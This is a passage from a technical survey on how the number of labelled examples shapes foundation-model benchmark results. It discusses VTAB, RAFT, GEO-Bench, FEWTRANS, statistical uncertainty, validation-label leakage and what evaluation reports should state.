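|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on counts of record entries | 8 better, 7 level, 0 worse | 1 better, 12 level, 2 worse | 2 better, 10 level, 3 worse |
| CLMBR-T-base, pre-trained on hospital records | 4 better, 10 level, 1 worse | 3 better, 10 level, 2 worse | 3 better, 10 level, 2 worse |

The pre-trained models' advantage over the trees had disappeared by 64 examples per class. With all the labels, the trees averaged an AUROC of 0.777 and both pre-trained models averaged 0.769. In the original EHRSHOT experiments, CLMBR-T-base was still ahead of the trees on average at 64 examples per class. Hegselmann and colleagues' trees were much stronger because they had more information, including test values and the timing of entries. The gap between the two pre-trained models barely changed with the number of labels.

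The two pre-trained models seem to capture different information, since a probe on both sets of outputs together scored 0.788, higher than the trees. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* also reports that simple methods are hard to beat on medical data.

On a second dataset, UK Biobank, with records of about 387,000 people, the pattern was reversed. With eight examples per class, the language model was significantly better than the trees on 2 of 25 tasks and worse on 1. With all the labels, it was significantly better on 8 and worse on 3. Its lead may not have grown, however, because scores from sixteen training examples vary so much from one sample to the next that even a large difference may not be statistically significant, whereas with all the labels a small one can be.

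## How do benchmarks decide how many labels to allow?

The number of labelled examples a benchmark lets each model learn from can determine the result. In the hospital-record tests by Hegselmann and colleagues, for example, allowing 8 examples per class would favour the language model over boosted trees, while allowing 64 would show little difference. Designers usually justify their number by saying it is close to what users have. Some add that tests with few labels separate models better or cost less to run.

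### VTAB and its 1,000 labels

Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, define a good pre-trained model as one that people can adapt to many different, unseen tasks with few labels. Their benchmark, VTAB for short, scores a learning algorithm A, meaning a pre-trained network together with a way of adapting it:

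Score(A, n) = E_T∼P [ s_T( A(D_T,n) ) ]

The score of a learning algorithm A is its average accuracy over tasks drawn from a distribution P. For each task, A produces a classifier from n labelled examples, and the benchmark measures the classifier's accuracy on the task's test images.

The formula leaves P and n open. Zhai and colleagues describe P informally, as "Tasks that a human can solve, from visual input alone", and approximate it with 19 hand-picked tasks. Seven use ordinary photographs, for example of flowers, pets or house numbers. Four use images from special equipment, such as satellite images and slides of lymph-node tissue. The other eight are about the structure of a scene, such as how many objects it contains or how far away the nearest one is, and most of those images are computer-generated. To check that people can do such tasks, Zhai and colleagues gave raters 20 examples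 per class from six of the datasets, without explaining what the classes meant. The raters beat chance on all six, with accuracy ranging from 49% at judging distances in a maze, where guessing gives 33%, to 99% at counting objects.

Zhai and colleagues chose 1,000 labels per task to approximate "a modest labelling budget". They suggest using 800 of these for training and 200 for validation, and they forbid using any further images to choose settings. They also forbid pre-training on the benchmark's own images, even without labels. The number of labels per class varies widely between tasks. The lymph-node slides, which have two classes, get 500 per class, while a set of scenes with 397 classes gets about 2.5.

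Zhai and colleagues also tested with the full datasets. They ran a large random search over learning rates, training lengths, image sizes and other settings for their best methods and the baseline trained from scratch. The table compares a ResNet-50 pre-trained to classify labelled ImageNet photographs with the same network trained from scratch. The gains are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Task | Training images | Gain, 1,000 labels | Gain, full dataset |
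|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 19 | 2,040 to 663,552 | 12.0 | 4.7 |
| Average of the five smallest | 2,040 to 5,711 | 22.8 | 14.2 |
| Average of the other 14 | 21,600 to 663,552 | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Patch Camelyon (lymph-node slides) | 294,912 | 3.2 | −3.9 |
| SmallNORB (camera elevation) | 36,450 | −21.3 | 4.5 |
| Clevr (distance) | 70,000 | −0.9 | 0.3 |

The average gain falls by more than half, as expected from the image experiments described earlier. But even at full size, five of the 19 datasets have fewer than 6,000 training images, and these five account for 80% of the remaining gain. On the other 14, pre-training adds little more than a point.

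In three tasks, whether pre-training helps or hurts depends on the number of labels. The SmallNORB task is to estimate how high the camera was from a photograph of a toy. With 1,000 labels, the model trained from scratch scored 79.1% and the pre-trained one only 57.8%, but with the full dataset the pre-trained one led. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the features learned from ImageNet don't capture camera elevation. That is plausible, because a network that learns to name objects from any angle can ignore the angle. On the lymph-node slides, where the task is to detect cancer, pre-training helped with 1,000 labels and hurt with the full dataset. The third change, on Clevr, is too small to matter.

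These gains also depend on how thoroughly the researchers tuned the models. When they tried only four combinations of settings per task, the gain at 1,000 labels was 23.5 points. A larger search halved that gain, because it raised the score of the model trained from scratch by 17.1 points and that of the pre-trained model by only 5.6.

VTAB lets developers adapt a network in any way they like, and Zhai and colleagues found that linear probes and full fine-tuning rank models differently. One of their networks, taken from the image generator BigGAN, had been trained to tell real photographs from generated ones. With a linear probe on 1,000 labels it scored 43.3%, ahead of two self-supervised networks trained on patches of images, but both were well ahead of it after fine-tuning. On many of the specialised and structured tasks, the two methods' rankings were only weakly correlated. Probes also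 gave lower accuracy. In the version of the test that needs less compute, the supervised network scored 57.3% with a probe and 65.6% after fine-tuning. Zhai and colleagues call linear evaluation a poor proxy for how few labels a model needs.

### Shots, percentages and fixed counts

Other benchmarks state the label limit in different units. *Few-shot Molecular Property Prediction* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of a C-way K-shot test, in which the model learns from K labelled examples of each of C classes, or C × K in total. In a regression task, which has no classes, K is the total.

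The table shows how many labels three common rules would allow on three of VTAB's datasets. Flowers102 contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower, and dSprites contains simple drawn shapes that the network has to classify into one of 16 positions.

| Rule | Flowers102 (2,040 images) | Patch Camelyon (294,912) | dSprites (663,552) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 510 labels | 10 labels | 80 labels |
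| 1% of the dataset | 20 | 2,949 | 6,636 |
| 1,000 per task | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

One per cent of dSprites is more than three times the size of Flowers102 and larger than any of VTAB's five smallest datasets. One per cent of Flowers102 is 20 photographs, so at least 82 of its 102 kinds of flower have no examples. An average over datasets "at 1%" therefore mixes nearly impossible tasks with tasks that have plenty of labels.

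K-shot tests give every class the same number of examples, so they understate how much labelling a task with rare classes takes. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Euclid VIS Imaging AI-Ready*, classified images of galaxies from the Euclid space telescope. In one of their tasks, only 3% of the galaxies were non-spiral. An astronomer would have to label about 500 random galaxies to find 16 non-spirals, but a 16-shot test would use only 32 labels, 16 from each class.

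Xie and colleagues used percentages instead, and reported them clearly. Their smallest budget was 1% of each task's data, which they state was between 405 and 873 labels, including validation labels. On the three more balanced tasks, a small classifier on frozen features had an F1 score, averaged over the two classes, of 0.80 to 0.86 with 1% of the labels and 0.90 to 0.95 with all of them. On the spiral task it scored 0.484 with 1% of the labels, slightly worse than always guessing "spiral", and only 0.496 with all 40,430. The 405 labels in the smaller set included only about 13 non-spirals. As in the lending data with few defaults, the total looked adequate but included too few rare examples, though the frozen features may also have lacked information the task needs. The labels in these tests are the confident predictions of another network, which may make the tasks easier than classifying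 galaxies from volunteers' answers.

Percentages can also stretch the meaning of "few". In *Towards Generalist Intelligence in Dentistry*, Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) call their tests of dental X-ray models "few-shot", but the tests use 25% to 100% of the labels. They report that on a test for jaw-joint disorders, their model scored 72.2% with a quarter of the labels, while the next-best model scored 69.4% with all of them. This result is useful to a clinic that has the same dataset, but it gives others little idea of how many patients they would have to label. Percentages do suit studies that follow a single dataset as it grows, as Marsocci and colleagues did with satellite images.

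Fixed counts are easier to interpret, though some are better justified than others. Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) give the most specific reason for theirs in *RAFT*, a benchmark of 11 text-classification tasks that people needed to do in practice, such as screening papers for a literature review. Each task comes with 50 labelled examples, roughly the number that users of Elicit, a research tool, were willing to label when they had a few thousand documents to classify. Alex and colleagues drew the 50 at random because real users can't easily collect a balanced set, and they supplied no validation data. As a result of the small sample, a task that sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories has no example for at least 27 of them. The models also receive the written instructions that human labellers would get, which makes up for some of the missing labels.

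On that banking task, crowd workers scored 0.607, the language model GPT-3 scored 0.299, and AdaBoost, a conventional method with no pre-training, scored 0.023. Over all 11 tasks, crowd workers averaged 0.735 and GPT-3 averaged 0.627. The following year, a fine-tuned model scored 0.758, higher than the crowd workers, according to *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022).

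*Benchmarking Foundation and Large Language Models for Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) allows ten labelled images per task. Its benchmark, FAME, tests how well models outline tumours, polyps and other regions in medical images. Each label is a mask that marks every pixel as inside or outside the region, so ten labels carry far more information than ten yes-or-no answers, and take longer to make. Liu and colleagues repeat each test with five separate sets of ten images and average the results. They fix only the number of labels and let each method use them in its own way, because a practitioner with ten labelled images can also choose how to use them. Extra examples helped only some of the models.

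NABench, a benchmark for models of DNA and RNA, also allows ten labels. The models predict how well variants of a sequence work, using measurements from 162 experiments. In *NABench*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for the ten-label test. Laboratories often can't afford many measurements, and the test shows how quickly a model approaches the score it reaches with full data. Both are good reasons to use few labels, but they would support 50 as well as 10. Testing with only one number of labels would have hidden a change in the ranking. The Evo family of models was clearly best with no labels, but many models built like BERT, an older kind of language model, overtook it once labels were available.

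A benchmark can avoid choosing a single number of labels by testing at many. Wornow and colleagues could do this on hospital records because they trained only a linear probe each time. Fine-tuning a whole network each time takes far more computation.

### Arguments for and against testing with few labels

GEO-Bench, a benchmark for satellite-image models, puts the case for small tests most directly. Its designers cut any dataset with more than 20,000 examples down to size at random. *GEO-Bench* (2023) gives these reasons:

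- Labels are usually scarce in real mapping tasks.
- Larger datasets can make it harder to tell apart two models of similar quality.
- Tasks with very large training sets don't usually benefit from pre-training, so they are less useful for the benchmark's purpose.
- Smaller datasets save computation, which researchers can spend on repeated runs.

*OlmoEarth* (2025) describes one dataset that was cut from 549,488 examples to 22,000 and another that was cut from 27,000 to 4,000. Researchers were still using the reduced sets in 2026, for example in *Emerging Flexible Designs for Geospatial Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026).

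VTAB's results support the claim that tests with few labels separate models better. With 1,000 labels, the three heavily tuned pre-trained networks averaged 71.2%, 71.5% and 72.7%. With the full datasets they averaged 91.1%, 91.3% and 91.4%, so the spread fell from 1.5 points to 0.3. On the task of locating shapes in dSprites, all three scored 100.0% with the full dataset, as did the network trained from scratch, so that test can't rank them. But few-label scores also vary more depending on which examples are drawn, so a wider spread does not guarantee a more reliable ranking.

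The argument that large datasets rarely benefit from pre-training is harder to accept. It makes sense for ranking foundation models against one another, but a benchmark that leaves out the sizes where pre-training stops helping can't show where that happens, and its average gain will look larger than many users would see. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025) goes further in this direction. The team kept 19 of 35 candidate datasets. One criterion was that a dataset must clearly separate strong foundation models from baseline models, so the team dropped datasets on which the models' scores overlapped. The new version still caps classification datasets at 20,000 examples, and most tasks that label individual pixels or objects at 5,000, but its stated reason is to limit computation.

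The main drawback of testing only with few labels is that the results don't show the score a model could reach with plenty. A hospital with 300,000 labelled tissue slides that relied on VTAB's 1,000-label result would start from ImageNet weights, and would probably end up with a worse classifier than if it had trained from scratch. Small tests can also miss the benefit of collecting more labels. On all four of VTAB's specialised tasks, a model trained from scratch on the full dataset beat every pre-trained model given 1,000 labels. On satellite images showing 45 kinds of land use, it scored 94.3%, while the best pre-trained model scored 82.1%. Zhai and colleagues conclude that on these tasks adding data helps more than any of the pre-training methods they tried. Some teams can't get more data, but many can buy more labels and need to know whether they would be worth the money.

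So the right budget depends mostly on how many labels people have or could get.

### How many labels do users have?

There is little evidence on how many labels users of foundation models have today. Most of it comes from published datasets, which mainly show how many labels somebody once collected and thought worth sharing.

| Field | What the source counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | Compounds per laboratory test | 94 on average |
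| Business documents | Documents per dataset | 198, 370, 439 and 538, plus one set of 13,079 single pages |
| Education | Students per dataset | Most often 100 to 499 |

The drug-discovery figure comes from FS-Mol, which *UniMatch* (2025) describes as a collection of 5,120 laboratory tests. Each test measures whether a set of compounds acts on a particular target and serves as a separate prediction task. FS-Mol was built for research on learning from few examples, so it may contain more small tests than the field as a whole. Its main setting of 16 labels seems partly influenced by other fields, since *Context-enriched molecule representations improve few-shot drug discovery* (2023) describes it as close to the 5-shot and 10-shot tests of computer vision. The labels also vary in quality. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found empty and duplicate records in ChEMBL, the public database behind FS-Mol,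 as well as severe imbalances among the most-studied targets.

The business figures come from *RealKIE* (2024), which presents five datasets for extracting facts from company documents. The datasets are meant to imitate industrial practice, where experts' time is expensive and only one person labels each document. The smallest set has 198 contracts averaging 85 pages each, so labelling it means reading almost 17,000 pages. The education figure comes from *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a survey of 172 published datasets, 107 of which report a number of students. The number of labels may differ from the number of students, since one student may supply hundreds of answers, or none that suits the task.

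For mapping, the closest thing to evidence is that Brown and colleagues allowed at most 300 labels per class for their satellite features because they considered that number realistic.

*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) is the one source that asked practitioners directly. It surveyed 144 people who work on language processing. Of the 138 who had run into difficulties because they lacked labelled data, 94% agreed that it is still a limiting factor. The survey also covered 33 projects that used active learning, in which a model picks the examples that a person should label next. Labelling stopped when the budget ran out in 39% of these projects, and at a number fixed in advance in only 12%. This suggests that money often decides how many labels a project ends up with. But 33 projects are too few to establish a typical number,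 and many respondents came through mailing lists or an email to people who had written papers on active learning, so they may not represent practitioners in general.

The right number of labels also depends on how many predictions a user needs. Someone with 3,000 documents to sort would do a third of the job by hand if they labelled the 1,000 that VTAB allows, which makes no sense, so RAFT's 50 suits them better. A hospital that expects to analyse a million scans could reasonably label 10,000. Better models may also lower the number, because people have no reason to make 500 labels if they find that 50 are enough.

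### Scoring a model over many tasks

VTAB's formula averages over a distribution of tasks, P, that Zhai and colleagues never define exactly. Patel and Balestriero (2025), in *taskpriors*, give this distribution a mathematical form called a Task Prior. They start from a fixed set of N images and treat every possible way of labelling them as a task. They describe each labelling only by which pairs of images share a label.

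Some labellings are more realistic than others, and Patel and Balestriero use a pre-trained reference network to decide which. The network gives a similarity K_ij for each pair of images i and j. The probability of a labelling is proportional to

exp( (sum of K_ij over all pairs with the same label) / T )

so a labelling that puts similar images together is more likely. The setting T, the temperature, controls how much more. Under this distribution, the probability that two particular images share a label is

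1 / (1 + exp(−K_ij/T))

If T is 0.5, two images with similarity 0.8 share a label with probability 0.83, and two with similarity −0.5 do so with probability 0.27. If T is 10, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.49, so the labels are nearly random.

Another model is scored using its similarities M_ij between the same images i and j. For a linear probe with squared error, the lowest error that the probe can reach on a labelling provably depends on a sum of these similarities over the pairs that share a label. The model's expected score over all tasks is then the sum, over all pairs, of M_ij times the probability that i and j share a label. A second formula gives the variance, which shows how evenly the model performs across tasks. Neither formula requires training a probe or collecting labels.

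These formulas treat each pair of images separately, so they allow some impossible tasks. For example, image 1 could share a label with image 2, and image 2 with image 3, while images 1 and 3 have different labels. For tests with real probes, Patel and Balestriero therefore add a sampler that assigns images to classes one at a time, favouring the class whose current members are most similar to the new image.

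They used it to generate two-class tasks from a set of ImageNet photographs, and trained linear probes on 33 vision models. Models with higher average accuracy also tended to vary less from task to task. The formulas' scores correlated imperfectly with the probes' accuracy. EfficientNet models scored best on the formulas, ahead of newer transformers, but the reference network was also an EfficientNet, so the tasks suited that kind of network. Choosing the reference network therefore determines the distribution of tasks, just as Zhai and colleagues determined theirs by picking 19 tasks.

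The method does not account for n, the number of labels. The theorem concerns how closely a probe can fit the labels of all N images, so two models with the same score could need very different numbers of labels to reach that fit.

### Averaging over label budgets

One can treat the label budget in the same way as Patel and Balestriero treat tasks, by giving each budget a weight equal to the share of users who have it. Suppose two models have these accuracies:

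| Labels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 90% |

A would score six points higher than B on a benchmark with 100 labels, but B would score one point higher with 1,000 and four points higher with 10,000. If 70% of users have 100 labels, 20% have 1,000 and 10% have 10,000, the weighted average is 0.7 × 80 + 0.2 × 84 + 0.1 × 86 = 81.4 for A and 77.8 for B. If the shares are 10%, 20% and 70% instead, A averages 85.0 and B averages 87.4. With 20% of users at 1,000 labels, A has the higher average only if more than 34% of users have 100. None of the evidence on label budgets is good enough to tell whether a field is above or below that threshold.

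Using these weights also means assuming that a percentage point is worth the same at every budget. At 100 labels, choosing A over B cuts the error rate from 26% to 20%, which removes 23% of the errors. At 10,000 labels, choosing B over A cuts it from 14% to 10%, which removes 29%. Measured this way, B's advantage at 10,000 labels is larger than A's at 100, so a benchmark that averaged relative errors would favour B more often.

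If a benchmark reports all three rows, nobody has to guess the shares. Users with 100 labels can choose A and the rest can choose B. The average accuracy is then 82.0% for the first group of users and 88.0% for the second, both 0.6 points higher than if everyone used the better single model. Testing three budgets takes more computing time than testing one, but the total can be modest. Zhai and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning and testing a ResNet-50 on all 19 VTAB tasks, with 1,000 labels each, takes three hours on one graphics processor from 2016.

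## How far can comparisons made with few labels be trusted?

In the example above, model A led model B by six points with 100 labels. If researchers had measured that lead, a reader would want to know three things before trusting it: how many images they tested on, which 100 examples they labelled, and whether they used other labelled images to choose the models' settings. Any of these can move a score by several points.

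### Chance in the test set

A test set is only a sample of the cases a model could meet. If a model is right with probability p and researchers test it on m independent examples, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/m)

An accuracy of 80% measured on 1,000 test examples has a standard error of 1.26 points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so the result is 80% ± 2.5 points. Halving this margin takes four times as many test examples. For a rare class, the margin depends mainly on how many examples of that class the test set holds. EHRSHOT's, for example, has 13 patients with coeliac disease.

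In *geo-eval-harness*, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) tested 100 models on 20 datasets of satellite and aerial images, using the same code for every model. For the six classification datasets, they estimated the margin of error by bootstrapping, which means drawing test examples at random with repeats, recomputing the score and seeing how much it varies. The median margin was 3.0 points on a dataset with 993 test images and 0.7 on one with 5,400. When they compared two of the ten best classification models on a single dataset, the models' 95% intervals overlapped 73% of the time.

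Lehmann and colleagues point out that overlapping confidence intervals do not show that two models are equally good. Models in a benchmark answer the same test questions, so a comparison should look at the examples that only one of them gets right. Suppose the first model scores 80% and the second 82% on the same 1,000 images. If the second model corrects 30 of the first one's mistakes and makes 10 new ones, its lead is 2 points ± 1.2. If it corrects 160 and makes 140 new ones, its lead is 2 points ± 3.4, which could easily be chance. The two models' individual confidence intervals overlap in both cases.

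Two models' 95% intervals can overlap even when their scores differ significantly, including when the models have separate test sets. If both scores have the same standard error, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, so a gap of about 2.8 times the standard error of one score is significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 3.9 times that standard error. For this reason, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, draw 83.4% intervals, which stop overlapping at 2.8.

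Longjohn and colleagues applied bootstrapping to VTAB's leaderboard for 1,000 labels, where the top two models average 68.0% and 67.6%. The difference, calculated before rounding, is 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.8, so the result doesn't establish which model is better. Both are clearly ahead of the third, at 66.4%. The researchers did not have the models' answers to individual images, so they simulated answers that match the published accuracies. Real answers would probably give narrower intervals, because two models tend to get the same images wrong.

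A model's rank also depends partly on luck in the choice of tasks. If VTAB's scene-structure tasks count for most of the score, the model in sixth place moves to first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) found the same sensitivity in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark with eight tasks. About 55 models were ranked on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks, and six different models came first on at least one set.

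### Chance in the labelled examples

The intervals in both bootstrapping studies describe already trained models, so they leave out how much the scores would have changed if the researchers had labelled different training examples. With few labels, this variation can be the larger source of error.

In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "sampling lottery" for the way results depend on which labelled examples are drawn. They fine-tuned DINOv2-small, an image model with self-supervised pre-training, on one labelled satellite image per class. The 95% interval for a single draw of images ran from below 50% accuracy to above 80%. Many studies average only three draws. With an interval that wide, averaging three draws would still leave a margin of error of almost nine percentage points, while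 averaging 600 would reduce it to 0.6.

The FEWTRANS benchmark draws 600 small tasks from each of ten datasets. Most tasks have 2 to 15 classes, with at most ten training images per class. Researchers test every model on the same tasks in the same order, so they can compare models task by task.

Drawing many tasks from one dataset has a limit, because the tasks share images. One of the FEWTRANS datasets has 5,640 photographs of textures. If 600 tasks have an average of 8.5 classes each, they involve about 5,100 choices of a class. Each choice needs at least one training and one test photograph, or over 10,000 in total, so many photographs must appear more than once. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that this reuse changes what a confidence interval means. The interval describes how much scores vary between tasks built from these particular images, so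 it can be too narrow for someone who will use the model on new images. Paired tests, which compare two models on the same tasks, solve part of the problem.

### Labels that nobody counts

A label budget should include validation labels, but researchers often choose settings, such as the wording of a prompt, on a validation set far larger than the training set. A user with few labels would not have such a large validation set. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023), for example, the smallest test on tissue images has 3,000 training images and 33,560 validation images, so the full label budget is about twelve times the number of training labels.

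In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) distinguish "tuned" few-shot learning, which relies on a large validation set, from "true" few-shot learning, which has only the few examples. They argue that a tuned method should be compared with a model trained on all the labels, including the validation labels, because a user who had those labels could train on them.

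Perez and colleagues gave nine language models five examples of a kind of fact, such as where people were born, and asked them to complete more facts of that kind. Each kind had up to 16 possible prompts. Choosing the prompt by cross-validation, which tests each example using the other four, gave accuracy 5 to 7 points lower than choosing it on held-out labels. For most of the models, the prompt chosen by cross-validation beat a random one only about 56% of the time. Perez and colleagues suggest that prompts have seemed to be worth so many labelled examples partly because researchers tune them on many examples.

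A small validation set is too noisy for choosing settings reliably. With 40 validation examples, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, and even with VTAB's 200 the margin is 5.5 points, so the setting that scores best is often just lucky. Cross-validation also trains on fewer examples than the final model will have, and the best settings may differ between the two sizes. With one example per class, cross-validation can't hold out an example without leaving its class with none to train on.

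Luo and colleagues call the practice of choosing settings with labels that users lack the "validation set illusion". Across ten one-shot tasks from the same satellite dataset, the best learning rate for the pre-trained weights varied from 0.000002 to 0.00005. On a single task, accuracy ranged from around 20% to more than 60%, depending on the settings.

Their remedy is a hyperparameter ensemble. Instead of searching for the best settings, they fine-tune the model once for each combination in a small grid and average the outputs:

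S(x) = (1/N) Σ gᵢ(x)

Here gᵢ(x) is the list of class scores that the model with the i-th combination gives to image x, and N is the number of combinations. The prediction is the class with the highest average score. The table shows one-shot accuracy, averaged over 50 tasks, for nine combinations of two learning rates.

| Dataset | Worst setting | Average setting | Best setting | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
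| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.5% | 60.0% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Aircraft | 60.5% | 61.4% | 61.9% | 63.4% |

Without using any validation labels, the ensemble comes close to the best single setting on EuroSAT and beats it on aircraft. The method still depends on labels from elsewhere, because Luo and colleagues centre the grid on settings that worked well on a separate dataset. It also takes at least nine training runs per task, and a user who can run only one network may score lower than the ensemble. Luo and colleagues say that the ensemble penalises methods that are sensitive to their settings, but the correlation between sensitivity and penalty is only 0.38.

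With this protocol, plain full fine-tuning of CLIP's image network scored 81.0% on average, and the best of seven more elaborate methods scored 82.3%. A linear probe scored 77.2%, which fits VTAB's finding that probes lag behind fine-tuning. Accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 68.9% to 85.3% across ten pre-trained models, so the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of method.

Luo and colleagues call the elaborate methods similar to fine-tuning partly because their intervals overlap. Since every method was tested on the same tasks, a paired test might still show that some of the differences are real. They ran such a test on LoRA, which freezes the pre-trained weights and trains small additions to them. Over 6,000 tasks, LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 0.85 points, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a million. However, they detected no difference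 on six of the ten datasets, so the advantage appears to be real but small.

Other work on models that combine images and text also relies on uncounted labels. *LAMP* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts CLIP by combining predictions from several of its layers. With budgets of up to 16 labelled images per class, it reports an average gain of 1.1 points on one network and 1.6 on another over a version that uses only the last layer. Those budgets leave out the validation images used to decide how much weight each layer gets. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports a worse problem in several published methods, which chose their settings on the test images.

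*Few-Shot, Now for Real* (2025) removed these advantages in medical imaging by testing existing methods with no validation set and with the class imbalance that real diseases produce. Performance fell consistently, and some methods did worse than the pre-trained model did with no labels.

One way to avoid validation labels is to fix all the settings in advance, as *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) does. But it takes one method's setting from the original paper, where that value worked best on ImageNet, so the method may still have an advantage on tasks that resemble ImageNet. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* instead retrieves extra images and uses them for validation. Because adapting to the task makes a model worse on the retrieved images, accuracy on them alone would always favour no adaptation. The method therefore looks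 for settings that improve results on the few labelled examples without lowering accuracy too much on the retrieved images.

### Rankings that change with the label budget

Even a carefully measured ranking of models may hold only for the number of labels used to measure it. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025) tested models on radar images of 40 kinds of vehicle. One was DINOv2, which had learned from ordinary photographs. A second continued DINOv2's self-supervised training on about 110,000 radar images, and a third also trained on about 68,000 images from the downstream training set, without their labels. The table shows each model's accuracy after adaptation with LoRA, averaged over the same ten draws of labelled images.

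| Labels per class | Total labels | DINOv2 | With radar images | With radar and downstream images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 14.8% | 22.1% | 51.7% |
| 25 | 1,000 | 25.3% | 34.2% | 65.4% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 39.7% | 45.5% | 74.3% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 61.5% | 60.5% | 82.7% |
| 250 | 10,000 | 82.7% | 79.6% | 91.6% |
| 500 | 20,000 | 91.8% | 90.1% | 96.1% |
| All | about 68,000 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 99.4% |

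The version with general radar training beat DINOv2 by 7.3 points with 10 labels per class, but trailed it by 1.0 point with 100 and 3.1 points with 250. Inkawhich reports only averages, so the 1.0-point gap may be chance. The 3.1-point gap is less likely to be, because it is averaged over ten draws that both models shared.

The reversal also depends on how the models are adapted. When Inkawhich froze both networks and trained a small classifier on their outputs, the radar version led at every number of labels, by 9.4 points with 10 labels per class and by 23.4 with all the labels. With LoRA, the labels can teach DINOv2 what it lacks about radar, which they can't do when the network is frozen.

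Singh and colleagues found that conclusions about robustness also change with the amount of labelled data. They trained image models on roughly 1,000 to 30,000 labelled images, then tested them on images from a different source, such as tissue slides from other hospitals. For example, CLIP with Model Soups, a technique that averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks, beat their reference model on slides from new hospitals when trained on all 302,436 images, but not when trained on 3,000 or 15,000.

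No single pre-trained model was best across the three datasets. On variants of ImageNet such as sketches and paintings, CLIP scored 57.4% without any labels, while DINO, a self-supervised model, averaged 22.0% across the low-label tests. On tissue slides from new hospitals, CLIP without labels scored 51.6%, barely better than guessing, while DINO averaged 84.3%. A model that leads on everyday photographs, or with plentiful labels, may therefore not lead on a specialised task with few labels.

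### Weak baselines and overlapping data

Comparing a pre-trained network with a badly tuned one trained from scratch exaggerates the benefit of pre-training. In VTAB, limiting the search for settings roughly doubled the measured gain. Even a well-tuned network trained from scratch can be the wrong baseline if a simpler method would do better with few labels.

Lehmann and colleagues included a simple baseline that needs no pre-training, random convolutional features. It passes each image through filters with random weights and trains a linear probe on the result. On ordinary colour images it did badly, averaging 53.4% over the six classification datasets, where the highest average was 76.8%. But one dataset, of tree species, also includes satellite and aircraft measurements of light that people can't see. With all of those channels, the random filters scored 64.2, and six large pre-trained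 models scored between 60.6 and 64.6. Some of the apparent benefit of a satellite foundation model on such a task may therefore come from the extra channels. Pre-training was still useful, because one large model reached 65.2 on the same dataset with colour alone.

For a model like CLIP, which can classify images from the names of the classes, researchers should also compare against its score with no labels. In one test, Luo and colleagues trained CLIP on some classes and tested it on others from the same dataset. CLIP averaged 69.3% without this training. Six methods designed for adapting such models lowered the score to between 64.4% and 68.7%, while plain fine-tuning raised it to between 70.6% and 71.3%.

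Overlap between the pre-training data and the downstream data can also inflate the gain, as the last column of the radar table shows. With 10 labels per class, training on the unlabelled downstream images raised accuracy by 29.6 points, from 22.1% to 51.7%. The increase was 12.0 points with 250 labels per class and 0.8 points with all the labels. The tests with the fewest labels are therefore the most sensitive to overlap.

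The test images in that experiment were new to the model, so the comparison is fair for an organisation that has a large archive of unlabelled images from its own sensor. It would be misleading for an organisation that plans to use a finished model on a new sensor. Some of the improvement comes from a larger and more varied pre-training set. On a separate radar dataset that did not appear in pre-training, the version pre-trained with the downstream images scored 72.9%, compared with 59.5% for the version pre-trained without them.

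In some of the harder tests, the pre-training set included unlabelled copies of test images. Inkawhich argues that this is acceptable if the goal is to label a known set of images, because a user could also train on those images before labelling them. Such results don't measure how well the model handles new images, and Inkawhich asks researchers to mark them clearly. VTAB forbids such overlap, but Longjohn and colleagues note that other benchmarks for foundation models don't guarantee its absence.

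### What a report should state

A reader can check for most of these errors if a study reports the following:

- **The number of labels**, as a total and per class. A percentage is useful only alongside the total.
- The number of validation labels, as part of that total. A team that sets some labels aside for choosing settings can still retrain on all of them afterwards, as Lehmann and colleagues do with their linear probes. If a method uses default settings instead, the study should say which data they came from.
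- The number of draws of labelled examples, and how much the results varied between them. If the gap between two models varies by 4 points from draw to draw, it takes about 60 draws to bring the margin on the average gap down to 1 point. All models should get the same draws, and publishing their individual predictions lets other researchers run paired tests.
- The results of a scratch baseline with its own settings at each label budget, and of the simplest method that a user might choose instead.
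- A learning curve that runs from the smallest realistic budget to all the available labels, with budgets that grow by a constant factor.

Researchers should also run the baselines themselves. Lehmann and colleagues cite an audit of 152 papers on satellite foundation models, which found 47 cases where papers reported scores at least five points apart for the same model, benchmark and protocol. In 18 of them, the gap was at least ten points. Differences in image preparation alone can cause gaps this large. When Lehmann and colleagues changed how they scaled the input values in their own tests, one score moved by 37.5 points.

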